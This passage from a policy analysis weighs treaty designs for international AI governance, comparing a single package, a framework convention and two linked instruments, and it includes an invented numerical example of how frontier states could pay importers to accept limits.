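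The ozone bargain was also easier because of the chemicals it covered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, available substitutes, and arrangements to spread the cost fairly. Chemical companies could sell the substitutes. A tested AI model can similarly replace an untested one, but a laboratory barred from training a more capable model has no substitute to sell. Officials could also measure the chemicals in tonnes, and a factory needed converting only once. AI models can be copied across borders without passing through customs, and the rules for them would need constant revision.

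The NPT offers a way to make access conditional on inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick have examined this as a model for AI. A country might get advanced chips if it let inspectors check how it used them. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers, each able to destroy the other, saw a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China have not reached that point on AI.

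Another advantage of the ozone treaty was that it paid countries whose cooperation mattered to its success. Growth in China and India alone could have cancelled out much of what richer countries cut. Few countries that import AI today could undermine a limit on frontier models in the same way.

### Three ways to write the agreement

| Design | Who could block it | If only half is ratified | Who might prefer it |
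|---|---|---|---|
| A single package | any state, under consensus; later, any state whose ratification the treaty requires | with importers alone, controls apply but few members can pay | Pakistan and others that want access in return for limits |
| A framework convention with separate protocols | few would block the convention; opponents would fight each protocol | states take the protocol they like and skip the other | the EU, and governments that have not made up their minds |
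| Two linked instruments with different members | the United States or China for limits; donors for benefits | one operates without the other, unless a clause prevents it | the United States and China, if they come to want limits |

In a **single package**, no part is agreed until every part is, and a state must accept all of the text or none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* comes close to this model by proposing safety, capacity-building, technology sharing and finance together. The United States could not accept the limits without the fund. But one dispute can block the whole text, as happened at the NPT conference in May. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but China and Russia objected to splitting the package, and the conference adopted neither the package nor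 the paragraphs.

The drafters would also have to decide when the package takes effect. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's emissions. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing power, to protect importers from being bound alone. Costa Rica's figures suggest that the United States hosts about 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters and China hosts 15%. If so, any threshold above 25% would give the United States a veto, while other countries could meet a threshold below 10% without either of them.

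A **framework convention**, like the one on tax, would leave the details to protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 discussion paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes one covering both sharing AI's benefits and reducing severe risks. More states can join a convention if it is vaguer. According to GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, the Council of Europe's negotiators chose broad principles for their AI convention partly because detailed rules might have put off signatories.

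The drawback is that later protocols can take years to take effect. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) notes that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention did, and the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources 21 years after its parent treaty. Such delays aren't inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol took effect within four months of its parent treaty. The paper recommends a hybrid that sets firm duties from the start where states already agree and lists further protocols they must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It also recommends making some benefits conditional on compliance.

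A hybrid would still let a government ratify the protocol on benefits and ignore the one on limits. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons partly addresses this problem by requiring each state that joins to accept at least two of its protocols. An AI convention could require states to accept one protocol on benefits and one on limits.

Under **two linked instruments**, a small group of states would agree on limits and a much larger group would agree on access. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) supports the first part, arguing for a narrow treaty on the most advanced general-purpose systems because covering all AI development would be infeasible. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) starts with the United States and China as the only members of its governing council. Other countries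 join later, encouraged by security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, pressured by sanctions.

Most importers would have no vote on the limits under such a design, so they would depend on the clause that links the two texts. The World Bank has a link of this kind, since it admits only members of the International Monetary Fund. An AI accord could similarly let its members' companies sell to governments in the access treaty only after those members had paid into the access fund.

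Without that clause, the two instruments could become rivals. In 2024 Villalobos and Maas warned that the United States and its allies might write a treaty on model safety while China and Global South countries wrote another on sharing benefits. Governments have since begun to divide along roughly these lines, though neither group has a treaty on its subject. China's cooperation organisation promotes access to AI, and the countries that signed the Paris Call on security are mostly rich.

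### An illustrative bargain

As an invented example, suppose 100 importing states would each lose 2 units of something both sides value by accepting controls, for a total of 200, and the frontier states would gain 300 from their acceptance. If the frontier states transferred between 200 and 300 units to the importing states, both sides would be better off. With a transfer of 250, each side would have a net gain of 50.

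Now suppose the importers, remembering Article VI, expect to receive only half of what the frontier states promise. They need promises worth 400 to expect 200. A government that means to keep its word won't promise 400 for a gain of 300, so the deal fails, even though both sides would have gained from it. A government that planned to default would promise 400, which gives the importers another reason to distrust a generous offer.

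The frontier states would pay at most 300, and even if they offer that much, the importers have to believe that at least two thirds of it will arrive. The frontier states can reassure them by paying part of the money before the controls begin, because the importers count that part at full value and the rest at half.

| Total transfer | Least that must come first | What importers expect to receive |
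|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100 + half of 200 = 200 |
| 250 | 150 | 150 + half of 100 = 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

The less the frontier states offer, the larger the share they have to pay in advance. A guarantee, such as money held by a bank that both sides accept or long-term pledges that a court can enforce, works as well as early payment if the importers trust it. Early payment shifts the risk to the frontier states, since importers could take the money and ignore the controls. Paying in instalments is a reasonable way to reduce that risk. The Multilateral Fund, for example, releases money for a country's plan in stages, after checks on earlier targets.

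The example also assumes that every importer loses the same amount. Suppose instead that 20 states lose 6 units each and 80 lose 1 each. The total is still 200, but if 250 units were split equally, each state would receive 2.5 and the 20 would refuse. They would probably be countries with large data centres or ambitious developers, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, and their acceptance would matter most. Covering everyone's losses exactly would send 120 of the 200 units to those 20 states, which are likely to be among the richer importers. The Group of 77 would find that hard to defend to its poorest members.

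### What would importers' acceptance be worth?

The figure of 300 may be far too high. If the frontier states gained only 1 unit from each importer's acceptance, they would pay at most 100 in total. The importers would lose 200 by accepting, so no schedule of payments could make the deal acceptable to both sides.

The best reason to share benefits is to prevent **havens**, countries where a developer could train a model that others had banned. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained the necessary chips. The fastest construction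 of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he suggests that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, which would still let them respond to such a rival.

Very few importers now have the money, electricity and chips to host frontier AI training. Malawi's signature would add almost nothing to a ban on such training, while the United Arab Emirates' would add a good deal. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to host developers trying to avoid the ban, so these countries' acceptance of it could matter more in five years than it does today.

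Stricter controls would also let importing states ask for more in return for their cooperation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above a trillion trillion operations, close to the scale of many current models. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 advanced processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Even the 70 or so processors that a developing country might get from Guterres's proposed fund would need monitoring. Frontier states would need nearly every country to cooperate with such a treaty, and importers would give up much more than by accepting tests.

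Havens for misuse are a related concern. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI with biosafety, where a failure in a poorer country can threaten rich ones. Criminals don't need a frontier data centre to run a dangerous model that somebody else trained. This gives rich countries a reason to pay for incident response teams in almost any country, though they could do so through ordinary aid rather than a treaty.

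Legitimacy is harder to value. If the United States and China agreed on limits alone, other governments might see the agreement as a cartel and help companies evade the limits. China, which presents itself as a partner of the Global South, would probably make some concessions to avoid that impression, but the current US administration shows little sign that it would.

Frontier states also have a more selfish reason to share. Dennis and colleagues, cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), suggest that benefit-sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. A ministry given a free year of computing time may become a paying customer, so the transfer could cost the supplier less than it is worth to the recipient. But a company can make that offer without asking the ministry's government to accept any controls. Data and minerals have the same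 weakness as bargaining chips, because buyers can get them from individual countries through ordinary contracts.

The United States already trades access to chips for restraint, one country at a time. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors to each of two state-backed companies, one in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. Washington evidently values some importers' cooperation, but it got that cooperation without a treaty, and from buyers who could pay full price. Poorer countries would share in such a bargain only if the most important importers, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, refused to make separate deals.

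### Should governments link the two?

The negotiation scholar James Sebenius argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that negotiators can choose which issues and parties to include, and that adding or removing them can decide the outcome. If talks on limiting frontier AI also covered access to the technology, countries that import AI would have something to gain, but the talks would bring in disputes about patents, trade and money.

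The economist Giovanni Maggi, whose classification Vaaßen summarises, distinguishes three ways governments can link two issues. They can negotiate them together, punish a breach on one by withdrawing cooperation on the other, or make participation in one depend on participation in the other. A single package by definition means negotiating the two issues together. Two separate AI treaties could still use the other two methods, for example by suspending the computing time of a country that hid a banned training run.

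That threat could reduce free-riding. A country benefits when others control dangerous models, even if it does nothing itself, but the managers of a computing pool can exclude it. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) examines when governments would vote to link two such issues. Linking them can increase cooperation on the issue that suffers from free-riding, but it can also shrink the group that cooperates on the other. An African government that would otherwise join a computing pool might stay out if membership came with limits on open-weight models.

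Linking two issues doesn't always make an agreement easier to enforce. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linkage helps when the issues are separate or can substitute for each other, but can hurt when each makes the other more valuable. Suppose access and safety are worth 1 unit each alone but 5 together. A country that has both and loses one loses 4 units. Under two separate treaties, it risks losing 4 for each breach, while under a combined treaty it risks only 5 for breaking both. The prime minister of Barbados has argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated. If she is right that each depends on the other, this model gives a reason to enforce them separately.

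Issue linkage has more theory than evidence behind it. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) noted that beyond a few case studies, nobody had shown systematically that linkage makes agreement more likely. He examined talks on European military alliances between 1860 and 1945 and found that they succeeded more often when one side also offered trade. Those talks usually involved a handful of governments, while a UN negotiation on AI could involve 193. According to Vaaßen, the economists Tollison and Willett, who wrote an early paper on linkage in 1979, expected it to become costly with many parties.

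The main objection to combining benefit-sharing and limits in one agreement is that it would delay urgent safety rules. The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex on sharing vaccines, for example, is still holding up the rest of that agreement. Anyone who expects dangerous AI models within a few years will be reluctant to wait for a formula for sharing computing time. Governments could probably agree much sooner on a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons if they negotiated it separately.

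Supporters of linkage reply that once rich countries have their safety rules, they will have little reason to fund development. In 2009 developed countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they did not reach that sum until 2022. Nuclear powers have a worse record on their promise to disarm. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a working paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

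Both objections are sound, but they apply to different limits. Incident warnings and pre-release tests cost importers little beyond staff, so governments could adopt these duties early, in a text that also funds the staff. Limits on open-weight models, chips or capabilities are costlier and should be strictly tied to benefits, with the first payment due before they take effect. A hybrid framework convention could handle both by containing the early duties itself and leaving the costlier limits to a protocol tied to the fund.

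The protocol should also expire unless its members renew it. Finke recommends a fixed period for limits on frontier AI, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. His main concern is when development could safely continue, but a fixed period would also give importers a chance to check whether the benefits had arrived. Non-nuclear states had such a chance in 1995, but gave up later ones by agreeing to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

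Finke notes, however, that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing for a surge, and importers might hold out for more money as the deadline approached. To reduce both risks, the drafters could let only the importers' duties lapse and keep the limits on the largest developers in force.
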